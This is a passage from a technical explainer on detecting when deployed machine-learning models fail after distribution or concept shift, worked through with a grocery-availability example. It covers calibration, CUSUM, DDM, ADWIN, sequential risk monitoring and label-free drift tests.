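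Rewards can also drift without any sudden change. Besbes and colleagues limit the total change in average rewards over T rounds to a variation budget, V. With K options, no policy can guarantee regret below the order of (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For two options, a budget of 1 and a million rounds, this is about 12,600, ignoring constants. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the policy's average reward stays below that of the best choices.

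### Why confidence stays the same

A classifier may also attach a confidence to each prediction, and it computes this number from the input and its stored parameters. A neural network typically produces a score z_k for every possible answer k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the formula doesn't use any outcomes. In a pure concept shift, the mix of inputs and the parameters stay the same, so the confidences do too, however many predictions are now wrong.

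Suppose the grocery model reports a confidence of 97.5% for packaged goods and 85% for fresh food, which matches its accuracy on each at approval. Its average confidence and overall accuracy are then both 95%. After the supplier's change, its average confidence is still 95%, but its accuracy is only 85%.

A common measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into buckets by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bucket, and averages the gaps:

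ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b of the n predictions fall into bucket b. With one bucket for packaged goods and one for fresh food, the error after the supplier's change is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 10 percentage points.

| Situation | Average confidence | Share of predictions right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Swing to fresh food | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
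| Supplier's new timetable | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The swing to fresh food is a covariate shift, and average confidence falls exactly as far as accuracy does, because the model's confidence on fresh food already matched its accuracy there and fresh food still behaves as it did. So whether confidence can serve as an alarm depends on the kind of shift.

A low calibration error isn't enough to make a model's confidence useful. A model that reported 95% for every item would also have had zero error at approval, but its confidence wouldn't have shown which items were riskier. Calibration error can also depend on the choice of buckets, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats it as a secondary measure for such reasons.

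### Shifted inputs and distant inputs

Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, under shift. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. The standard repair at the time was temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out data to improve calibration. This worked on undistorted images but worked less and less well as the distortion grew. Ovadia and colleagues also randomly replaced some of the input categories in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, and there temperature scaling made the predicted probabilities worse than no repair. The best method overall was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and five networks gave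 most of the benefit.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this experiment and two well-known later ones changed the inputs but not the labels. A distorted image gives the network something unusual to respond to, but a pure concept shift leaves the inputs looking the same, so an ensemble trained on the old data would give the same answers with the same confidence as before.

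Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network is almost always highly confident about inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network replaces negative intermediate values with zero. As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, this divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the input, Vx + a. An input moved outward in a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the highest score and the others normally grows in proportion to the distance. With two possible answers, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

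Suppose a neural-network version of the grocery model uses the number of orders in the past hour as an input. In a wave of panic buying like that of 2020, this number could go far beyond anything in the training data, and the model's confidence could rise towards 100% just when that data was least relevant. The theorem is less relevant to images, because pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. For such inputs, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that penalizes high confidence far from the data, and report that it greatly reduces the problem without hurting accuracy on the original task.

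### Recent measurements

Newer models still have this problem, though its size varies widely. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55 percentage points when networks trained on photographs classified sketches of the same kinds of objects. The paper's correction, designed for covariate shift, often reduced this to below 15. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models pretrained on satellite images. Temperature scaling on clear images barely changed one model's calibration error under cloud, which went from 40.0 to 40.3 points. The good results for ensembles do not always hold either, since an ensemble reduced another model's error by 2.6 points under moderate cloud but increased it by 2.7 points under the heaviest.

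The errors can be much smaller for language models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems in languages other than those used for calibration. The models' token probabilities (the probabilities they assign to the words they produce) had an average calibration error of 14 points, compared with 8 for the proposed method. A variant that did well on familiar data did worse than the raw token probabilities when the shift was between sets of mathematics problems. This matches an earlier finding by Ovadia and colleagues that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

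Calibration learned on one kind of question sometimes carries over to others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning, and their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions. When calibration fails, the model is often overconfident, which is the more dangerous error. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that overconfidence was the main failure of Mistral-7B, a small language model, on data unlike its training data.

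All these tests change the kind of question, but facts that change after training are closer to the grocery model's problem. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small open language models about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. The models' training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, for example, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique.

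Such stale answers were on average less certain than correct ones, with an entropy of 1.99 compared with 1.12. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible words. But a screen that flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of the stale ones, and 31% of stale answers were more confident than the median correct answer. Elbadry and colleagues explain that the model is retrieving something it learned, and that its confidence reflects how strongly it retrieves the answer, not whether the answer is still true. The models were small and had to answer from memory, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems that can look things up. The explanation would still apply to whatever those systems answer from memory.

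Confidence estimates can also become outdated when the model changes and the world doesn't. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compares successive versions of open language models saved during training. It singles out questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly, where a good confidence estimate should change with the model's knowledge. One test used *Jeopardy!* questions and a model called Marin 8B, with the probability of the model's preferred answer as its confidence. Over all questions, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 89% of pairs, as good as an estimator trained on the later versions. On the questions where the model's knowledge had changed, the figure was 76%, compared with 82.5% for the trained estimator. Wang and colleagues suggest that an estimator can look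 well calibrated by relying on features such as a question's difficulty, which stay the same when the model learns or forgets the answer.

A model's calibration doesn't necessarily worsen steadily with age. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested the expectation that calibration error in models predicting clicks on advertisements would grow with the number of days since training. None of the models showed this pattern. Their errors rose and fell from day to day, and a model that overestimated clicks on a given date after one training run could be nearly right on the same date after another. The test covered only short gaps, and the paper does not claim to refute reports of steady decay in commercial systems. The result is still evidence against assuming that a model is safe for a fixed number of days after training. Adjusting badly calibrated models with recent outcomes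 usually helped.

The main obstacle to such repairs is that they require outcomes. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a video-language model and estimates whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's calibration error was 10 to 14 points on familiar data and 81 points on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, the probe was right 14% of the time with its old decision threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen for the benchmark.

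The improvement may be less impressive than it looks. The two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the old threshold gave nearly every case one answer and the new threshold gave nearly all of them the other. Even this repair required labelled cases from the benchmark. Temperature scaling could not replace them, because it does not change which cases fall above a fixed threshold. When the share of positive cases had not changed, using the same labels to adjust the probe made it slightly less accurate. Anyone deploying the probe would therefore need to know how common positive cases were in the new setting before deciding whether to adjust it.

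## Detecting a break from outcomes

Outcomes give the most direct evidence of a break, because they show how often the model is wrong. Bayram and colleagues point out that error-tracking detectors respond to a change only if it affects performance, but need outcomes soon after the predictions. Suppose the grocery service picks 100 ordered items at random every day and promptly records whether the model was right about each one. Because the items are chosen at random, the sample's error rate is an unbiased estimate of the model's risk.

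### One bad day

A risk of 5% means an average of five errors a day, but chance alone produces ten or more on about one day in 35, or ten days a year. A day with exactly ten errors is only about 2.7 times as likely at a risk of 15% as at 5%. If the probability that the risk had risen to 15% was 1% before such a day, it should be just under 3% afterwards. A day with 15 errors is about 1,100 times as likely at the higher risk, and would raise the probability from 1% to about 92%.

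The service might instead run an ordinary significance test every evening and raise an alarm if the number of errors is so high that a working model would reach it less than 5% of the time. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is up to 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

Pooling all the data so far doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated random sequences of zeros and ones in which 60% of the values were ones on average. For each sequence, they computed an ordinary lower bound on that percentage, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met this target when they used it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as the data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%, and with unlimited data that share would approach 100%.

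One repair is to divide the false-alarm allowance among the tests. If the total is 10% and each test gets half as much as the one before, the thirtieth test gets less than one ten-billionth, so it can hardly ever raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried shares that shrink more slowly. These worked better, but the resulting bounds were still looser than one designed for continuous monitoring. Dividing the allowance makes the tests stricter than necessary, because successive tests share most of their data and so tend to raise false alarms together.

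### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a classic method for continuous monitoring. It keeps one running score of the evidence for a break. In the grocery example, the service compares a risk of 5% with a risk of 15%:

- An error is three times as likely at 15%, so it adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10.
- A right prediction is slightly less likely at 15%, so it adds ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.11.
- If the sum would fall below zero, the service sets it to zero.
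- If the sum reaches ln(10,000) = 9.2, the service raises an alarm.

| Next outcomes | Change | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One right prediction | −0.11, stopped at zero | 0 |
| One error | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| Five right predictions | −0.56 | 0.54 |
| One error | +1.10 | 1.64 |
| Twenty right predictions | −2.22, stopped at zero | 0 |

About ten correct predictions cancel one error, and nine errors in a row raise an alarm if the sum starts at zero. Logarithms let the service add evidence instead of multiplying it. A sum of 9.2 means the outcomes since the sum last left zero are 10,000 times as likely at a risk of 15% as at 5%.

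The floor at zero prevents a good record from delaying the alarm. At a risk of 5%, each case lowers the sum by 0.051 on average. Without the floor, 10,000 such cases would bring it to about −507, and after the supplier's change the sum would take about 7,200 cases to return to zero.

The threshold controls false alarms. If the model still works, the likelihood ratio computed from any given case onward has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of ever reaching 10,000. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new ratio at every case and raising an alarm when any of them reaches 10,000. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by Gary Lorden implying that such a procedure runs for an average of at least 10,000 cases before a false alarm, or at least 100 days at 100 checks a day. The true average is usually longer.

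How long does a real break go unnoticed? After the supplier's change, the average change in the sum per case is

0.15 × ln(0.15/0.05) + 0.85 × ln(0.85/0.95) = 0.165 − 0.095 = 0.070

This number is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two error rates, which measures how much evidence one case provides on average for the true rate over the other. The sum has to climb 9.2, so the delay is about

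9.2 / 0.070 = 131 checked cases

and the alarm comes on the second day. This is a first-order estimate. It ignores the floor, which shortens the delay a little, and the fact that the last error usually carries the sum past the threshold, which lengthens it. Fewer false alarms cost surprisingly little. Raising the threshold to ln(100,000) makes the guaranteed average run ten times as long and adds only about 33 cases to the delay.

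### What CUSUM needs to know

The service had to choose both error rates in advance. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues give a simpler form of CUSUM in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (2026), which makes the effect of this choice easier to see:

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − k), with an alarm when g_t > h

Here e_t is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The grocery version uses the same rule with k = 0.092 and h = 7.6, so the sum tends to rise when the error rate is above 9.2% and fall when it is below. If the error rate rises to 30%, detection takes about 37 cases, and if it rises to 12%, detection takes up to 270. If it rises only to 8%, the alarm will go off only by chance.

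This is about right for a service with a 10% limit. To catch a rise to 8%, a service would have to compare 5% with 8%, and the expected delay would be about 1,140 cases. The sum would also tend to rise from the first day if the service had underestimated the original error rate, for example by assuming 5% when the model's true risk at approval was 9.5%.

CUSUM's guarantee also assumes that errors are independent. When a lorry breaks down, twenty products may be missing from the same store on the same morning. Twenty errors in a row would add 22 to the sum, although they are all one event. The service could count each morning at each store as one case, or raise the threshold based on how errors clustered in the past.

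### DDM and ADWIN

Two widely used detectors don't need the size of the change in advance. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) assumes that the error rate of a learning model falls or stays level as long as the world does not change. After i outcomes, it computes the share of errors so far, p_i, and the standard deviation of that share:

s_i = √(p_i (1 − p_i) / i)

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) stores the error rate p and its standard deviation s from the moment when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by two stored standard deviations, and reports a change at three. With the usual settings, it does neither until it has seen at least 30 outcomes.

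DDM has the same problem as the averaging learner, because p_i is an average over all cases since the last reset. Suppose the grocery model's measured error rate has settled at 5% and then jumps to 15%. If the jump comes after 1,000 cases, DDM needs about 155 more to detect it. After 10,000 cases it needs about 450 more, and after 100,000 about 1,400. The delay grows more slowly than the record because a longer record also makes the average less noisy, so DDM can detect a smaller rise.

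Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) keeps a window of recent outcomes that grows as long as nothing seems to change. It considers ways to cut the window into an older and a newer part and compares their error rates. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the oldest data. In its basic form, the largest gap that it tolerates is

√( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with m = n_old × n_new / (n_old + n_new)

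where n is the length of the window, n_old and n_new are the lengths of its parts, and δ sets the false-alarm rate. With δ = 0.002 and 10,000 cases at 5%, ADWIN needs about 920 cases at 15% before the gap of 10 percentage points is large enough. The formula allows for the most variable outcomes possible. A version that uses the actual variance, which is low when errors are rare, needs about 360.

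Both detectors thus need more cases than a CUSUM set up with the right error rates. They also report changes that wouldn't count as a break for the service. Given enough data, each will react to a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, and ADWIN in this form will react to an improvement too.

### A comparison with late and missing outcomes

Alencar and colleagues tested 16 detectors, counting variants, on artificial streams of 100,000 cases, with known changes at cases 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000. The streams came from seven generator settings, and the changes were either sudden or spread over 500 cases. A decision tree made the predictions and was reset whenever a detector reported a change. In one set of experiments, outcomes arrived up to 10,000 cases late, and in another, up to 99% never arrived. Alencar and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times and reported medians.

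The results for DDM and ADWIN with sudden changes include the following:

| Generator and condition | Detector | Changes found, of 4 | Alarms in total | Average delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 10,000 cases late | DDM | 4 | 4 | 10,074 |
| Mixed, 10,000 cases late | ADWIN | 4 | 4 | 10,032 |
| First Agrawal setting, 10,000 cases late | DDM | 4 | 4 | 10,302 |
| First Agrawal setting, 10,000 cases late | ADWIN | 4 | 11 | 3,660 |
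| Waveform, 10,000 cases late | DDM | 0 | 0 | – |
| Waveform, 10,000 cases late | ADWIN | 0 | 0 | – |
| Mixed, 99% missing | DDM | 4 | 378.5 | 14 |
| Mixed, 99% missing | ADWIN | 4 | 348 | 46 |

On the Mixed stream with late outcomes, both detectors worked almost perfectly. One needed 74 cases and the other 32 once outcomes began to arrive, and the rest of the delay came from the wait for outcomes. On the Waveform stream, they typically found nothing, so a detector that works well on one kind of data may fail on another.

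A short delay in this table can result from false alarms. ADWIN's average delay on the Agrawal stream is 3,660 cases, but when outcomes arrive 10,000 cases late, no detector can have evidence of a change that soon. The average must therefore include alarms that fell soon after a change by chance. A detector based on the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a standard test for comparing two samples, is an extreme example. It appeared to detect all four changes on every stream, but it raised about 2,400 alarms on the Mixed stream with late outcomes. Alencar and colleagues attribute its apparent success to these false alarms.

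The results with 99% of outcomes missing are harder to interpret. Only about 1,000 outcomes were left, and DDM had to wait for 30 of them before it could report a change. If it started again after each alarm, it could have raised at most about 33 alarms, but the count was 378.5. The count may include repeated signals from a single alarm, or the missing outcomes may have entered the calculation in some other way. The median delay of 14 cases is also suspicious, because 14 cases would usually include no outcomes. These figures are good evidence that something went badly wrong, but they don't reliably show how often DDM would raise false alarms in a real service that checks 1% of its cases.

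### Monitoring the risk

The grocery service wants to know whether the risk has passed its limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas test this directly, with a method that later work calls supervised risk monitoring. It has three steps:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper bound U on R_0 from held-out cases.
2. After each new outcome, or each batch, compute a lower bound L_t on the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began.
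3. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

The lower bound has to be valid at all times simultaneously. An ordinary 97.5% bound has a 2.5% chance of being too high at each sample size, so checking it repeatedly raises the chance that it is too high at least once. A time-uniform bound keeps that overall chance to at most 2.5%, however often the service recomputes it, which makes it looser than an ordinary bound at any single time.

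Suppose the running risk never exceeds R_0 + ε, so any alarm would be false. If both bounds hold, L_t ≤ running risk ≤ R_0 + ε ≤ U + ε, and there is no alarm. A false alarm can happen only if at least one bound fails, so its probability is at most the sum of the bounds' failure probabilities. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for any type of shift, even if the risk keeps changing, provided the loss has a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, and the cases are independent.

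The size of the held-out sample also affects the alarm. Zhang and colleagues give a simple formula for the margin to add to the measured error rate:

√( ln(1/δ_S) / (2n) )

where n is the number of held-out cases and δ_S is the failure probability of the upper bound. With 1,000 held-out orders and δ_S = 2.5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. If the measured error rate is 5% and the tolerance is 5 points, the service cannot raise an alarm until it is confident that the running risk is above 14.3%. This is almost as high as the risk after the supplier's change. With 10,000 held-out orders, the figure falls to 11.4%. Bounds that take the variance of the losses into account are tighter. The one that Podkopaev and Ramdas used in their simulations added about 2.5 points with 1,000 cases.

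They also tested the method on images. A small network trained on clean handwritten digits received distorted ones in batches of 50, and the monitor tested for a 10-point rise in the error rate. Only one distortion, moving the digit within the image, was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In another test, which added three levels of fog to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently raised an alarm.

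Podkopaev and Ramdas compared their method with conformal test martingales, which use bets to test whether data come from one unchanging distribution. In the simulations, the martingales behaved much the same under a slow, harmless drift and a slow, harmful one, even though the bets depended on how well the model predicted each outcome. When a harmful shift was present from the first case, the martingales did not detect it, because the data never changed after monitoring began. Supervised risk monitoring can detect such a shift because it compares the model's errors on new outcomes with its error rate before deployment.

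Its weakness is the running average. Suppose a stricter service sets a tolerance of 2 points, so that its limit is 7%, and the model handles 10,000 cases at a risk of 5% before the supplier's change. After n more cases at 15%, the running risk is

(500 + 0.15n) / (10,000 + n)

which reaches 7% at n = 2,500. That is how long it takes for the average itself to cross the limit. The alarm comes later, because the lower bound is below the average and U is above R_0. If the two margins add up to 1 point, it takes about 4,300 cases. The false-alarm guarantee still holds during this time, but it covers only alarms that come when they shouldn't.

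### Windows and bets

A windowed monitor limits the problem by averaging only recent cases. With a window of 500, the expected average passes 10% about 250 cases after the break, however long the model worked before. A limit of 7% is less practical because chance moves the average of 500 cases by about 1 point in either direction, so a model with a risk of 5% would often appear to exceed it. The service also checks many overlapping windows, so it needs a correction for repeated testing.

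Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid the running average in another way. Their method tests whether the risk at any single step has exceeded a limit c, using imaginary bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is making too many errors. After each outcome, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(z − c)

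where z is the loss on that case and λ is the size of the bet, chosen only from earlier outcomes. If the risk never exceeds c, no betting strategy can expect to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm therefore comes at a wealth of 20.

Suppose c is 10% and λ is 0.556. Each error then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.944. These multipliers equal 0.15/0.10 and 0.85/0.90, so this bet gives the same evidence as a CUSUM that compares 10% with 15%. If the grocery model has a risk of 15% from its first day, the monitor reaches a wealth of 20 after about 245 cases.

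But this monitor's wealth can fall arbitrarily close to zero. If it made the same bet through 10,000 cases at a risk of 5%, it would lose nearly all its wealth, and it would then need about 28,000 cases at 15% to get back to 1. A better strategy bets little or nothing while errors are rare, but it needs a rule for when to bet more. If that rule relies on the average of all past outcomes, the monitor will again be slow to detect a break.

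The service could also reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is equivalent to CUSUM's floor, but this weakens the guarantee. Each reset starts a new test, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited to δ. Lorden's result guarantees only an average of 1/δ cases before a false alarm, which is 20 cases for δ = 5%. Setting δ = 1/10,000 raises the guaranteed average to a more useful 10,000 cases, and the delay after the supplier's change is then about 750 cases.

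The table compares these monitors on a jump from 5% to 15% after 10,000 cases. Their false-alarm rates differ, so the table does not rank them.

| Monitor | What the service must choose | Approximate delay in cases |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, 5% against 15% | Both error rates, threshold | 131 |
| Average of the last 500 cases | Limit of 10%, window length | 250 |
| DDM | Number of standard deviations | 450 |
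| Betting with resets | Limit of 10%, size of bet, threshold | 750 |
| ADWIN, basic form | False-alarm setting | 920 |
| Running average | Limit of 7% | More than 2,500 |
| Running average | Limit of 10% | More than 10,000 |

Timans and colleagues use their method to monitor many versions of a decision rule at once. The grocery service could use it to monitor several thresholds for how confident the model must be before the app offers an item. It would run one betting process for each threshold and drop a threshold when its process raised an alarm. If no thresholds were left, the model itself would need revision. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover a service that keeps switching to whichever remaining threshold looks best.

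An older method, rolling risk control, adjusts the rule without raising an alarm. In the grocery service, the app would become slightly more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each correct prediction. Timans and colleagues show that these adjustments add up the same differences between loss and limit that a monitor could use as evidence. The method works only if more caution reliably lowers the risk. It could also hide the supplier's change from the engineers, because the app would stop offering spaghetti in the morning.

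### Late outcomes

The grocery service learns its outcomes within hours, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a customer repays a loan. The detectors remain valid despite a delay, and Podkopaev and Ramdas note that their method also works when outcomes arrive late and in batches. But an alarm then reflects how the model performed when it made those predictions, not how it performs now. If the grocery service received its outcomes 30 days late, CUSUM would still need about 131 cases, but the first of them would arrive only after the model had been wrong on 15% of orders for a month.

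Late outcomes also affect retraining. *Structuring the Processing Frameworks for Data Stream Evaluation and Application* (2024), by Komorniczak, Ksieniewicz and Zyblewski, describes a system that retrains only after a detector such as DDM or ADWIN reports a change. It then trains on the newest cases with known outcomes, which are as old as the delay in receiving outcomes. The grocery service would have 31 days of orders since the supplier's change but outcomes for little more than one day's orders. If the supplier used the afternoon timetable only in December, the retrained model would be ready in January and would again be wrong, because the supplier no longer used that timetable.

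Alencar and colleagues tested a decision tree combined with ADWIN on an Agrawal stream with four sudden changes. The tree's accuracy was 81% when outcomes arrived immediately, but delaying them reduced it to 66% and made the tree take longer to recover after each change.

Early outcomes can also be biased when some kinds of outcome take longer to arrive than others. A loan may default after three months, but the bank doesn't know that a loan has been fully repaid until the end of its term. The earliest outcomes from a new group of loans are therefore mostly defaults. A bank that entered them into CUSUM as they arrived would see a break every time. It should compare loans of the same age, for example by counting how many in each group defaulted within six months.

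When outcomes are scarce as well as late, Zhang and colleagues supplement them with a second model's estimates and use the known outcomes to correct the bias in those estimates.

### Complaints and overrides

Many service operators learn about errors before measuring any, because customers complain or workers override the model's answers. This feedback is often fast and free, but it doesn't come from a random sample.

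Suppose one in ten customers complains when an item is missing, and all the grocery model's errors are missing items. The supplier's change then raises complaints from 0.5% to 1.5% of ordered items. A CUSUM on complaints, with the same threshold, needs about 1,400 orders to detect this, compared with 131 checked orders. But the service checks only 100 orders a day, while complaints can come from any order. With 5,000 orders a day, complaints would set off the alarm on the first day.

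The complaint rate can also change when the error rate does not, for example because the app gets a more visible "report a problem" button. Customers rarely complain about errors they cannot see. If the model wrongly hides an item that is in the store, most will buy something else. Overrides are also an unreliable measure of errors, because a worker who has come to trust the model may stop overriding it, and one who has lost patience may override it even when it is right.

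Such feedback can be hard to interpret. The Epic Sepsis Model alerts hospital staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that there were too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*). *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, 2021) attributes the spurious alerts to changes in the patient population during the pandemic.

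Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of the increase came from a fall in the number of patients, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations and the sicker patients remained. But if only patients without alerts had left, the share would have risen to just 14%. The number of alerts also rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, so the nurses were right that the system was producing more of them.

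Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so their results don't show that it fell. They note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time. The pandemic could plausibly have caused a concept shift. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, it changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since many patients now had a fever for another reason. But the same article cites a Michigan study of hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, in which the algorithm missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. Because those data predate the pandemic, they suggest that the model was already performing poorly and cannot show that the pandemic made it fail.

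The hospital had good reason to pause the alerts without settling this question, because the number of alerts was itself a burden. To find out whether the model had broken, the hospital would have needed to review random samples of patients from before and after the first COVID-19 cases. The samples would have to include patients without alerts, since nurses could report alerts that seemed wrong but not patients the model had missed.

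## Detecting a break without outcomes

A bank may wait years to learn whether a customer repays a loan, but it has the application and its model's prediction on the first day. Monitors that work without outcomes use only inputs and predictions like these. They track a proxy for the unknown error, such as the model's confidence.

### Two worlds with the same orders

Suppose the grocery service faces two possible futures. In world A, the supplier keeps delivering overnight and the model is wrong for 5% of ordered items. In world B, the supplier switches to afternoons and the model is wrong for 15%. Customers know nothing about deliveries, so they order the same items at the same hours in both worlds.

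From these orders, a monitor can compute the model's predictions and confidences, the predictions of any other model, and comparisons with old records. The orders have the same distribution in both worlds, and the models and records are identical. Everything computed from them therefore has the same distribution too, and

P(alarm in world A) = P(alarm in world B)

If the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of months in world A, it detects the supplier's change in 5% of months in world B. More orders or a different statistic cannot raise this detection rate at the same false alarm rate.

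The argument requires the inputs to stay exactly the same, but real changes often affect them. After a few mornings without spaghetti, customers may start ordering it in the evening. The panic buying of 2020 changed both what people ordered and what was on the shelves, so a test on the orders alone would probably have raised an alarm. But such a test detects a side effect of the break, and the inputs can also change without a break.

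Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, simulated a pure concept shift using 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. A model trained on loans from 2008 scored those of the next ten years, while four measures tracked changes in the inputs, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions and its confidence. Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013, and left the inputs unchanged. The reversals did not change any of the four measures in any year.

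This result was certain in advance because none of the measures uses outcomes. It confirms that the software works as intended but adds no evidence to the argument. Solozobov also added noise to three of the inputs, which changed the measures, but their values were identical whether or not a fifth of the outcomes were also reversed.

### Comparing old and new inputs

The simplest monitors test whether the mix of inputs has changed. One common measure in finance is the population stability index, which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's old and new share:

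PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A common rule of thumb is to raise an alarm when the index exceeds 0.2. At approval, 80% of the grocery service's orders were for packaged goods and 20% for fresh food. If the shares swap, the index is 0.6 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 4 = 1.66, and the alarm is warranted because the risk rises to 12.5%. If packaged goods instead grow to 98% of orders, the index is 0.45, which also triggers the alarm, although the risk has fallen to 2.75%.

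When inputs have many features, detecting a shift requires measuring the distance between the whole sample of old cases and the whole sample of new ones. The earth mover's distance is the least total movement that turns one sample into the other. The maximum mean discrepancy measures how much more cases resemble others in their own sample than those in the other sample. A permutation test checks whether a distance is larger than chance would explain. It repeatedly shuffles the old and new cases together, splits them into two samples and recomputes the distance, which is slow for large samples.

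Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, avoid the shuffling by working in batches:

1. Split the training cases, a separate set of old cases and the new cases into the same number of batches.
2. Measure the distance from each training batch to one old batch and to one new batch.
3. Run a paired t-test on the differences between these two distances, and raise an alarm if the average difference is too far from zero to be chance.

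Ignoring constants, the earth mover's distance takes about 2,500 times less computation on 50 batches of 100 cases than on all 5,000 cases at once. The t-test assumes that the batches are independent and that there are enough of them for the average difference to be roughly normally distributed. Tan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data. They state that without outcomes it can detect a change in P(Y|X) only if P(X) changes too.

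With enough data, an input test will also detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every such test found a highly significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice. In the unaltered Lending Club data, all four measures were above their alarm thresholds every year from 2012 to 2018, so they would give a lender little guidance on when to retrain.

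### Confidence as an estimate of error

A monitor can do better by asking how difficult the new inputs are for this particular model. For a classifier, the chance of an error on input x is the total probability of all the answers it did not choose. The classifier's own probabilities give an estimate:

chance of error on x ≈ 1 − confidence on x

The monitor estimates the risk by averaging this over the new cases, and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds the limit. The approximation is good only if the model is still well calibrated.

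| Situation | Stability index | Error estimated from confidence | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Packaged goods grow to 98% of orders | 0.45 | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| Swing to fresh food | 1.66 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Supplier's new timetable | 0 | 5% | 15% |

Unlike the stability index, average confidence distinguishes the harmless change in orders from the harmful one. The match in those rows is perfect only because the example model is perfectly calibrated for each kind of food. When a model is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, the estimated error is too low.

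Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Leveraging unlabeled data to predict out-of-distribution performance* (2022). Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out predictions below it equals the model's error rate on that data. If the grocery model is wrong on 5% of held-out orders, and 5% of its predictions for those orders have confidence below 70%, the threshold is 70%. If 12% of new predictions then fall below 70%, the estimated error rate is 12%.

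This corrects for a model that is equally overconfident everywhere, because only the order of the confidences matters. It still assumes that the share of low-confidence predictions will keep matching the share of errors. After the supplier's change, 5% of predictions still fall below 70% confidence, so the estimated error rate stays at 5%.

### Models that fit the old data but disagree

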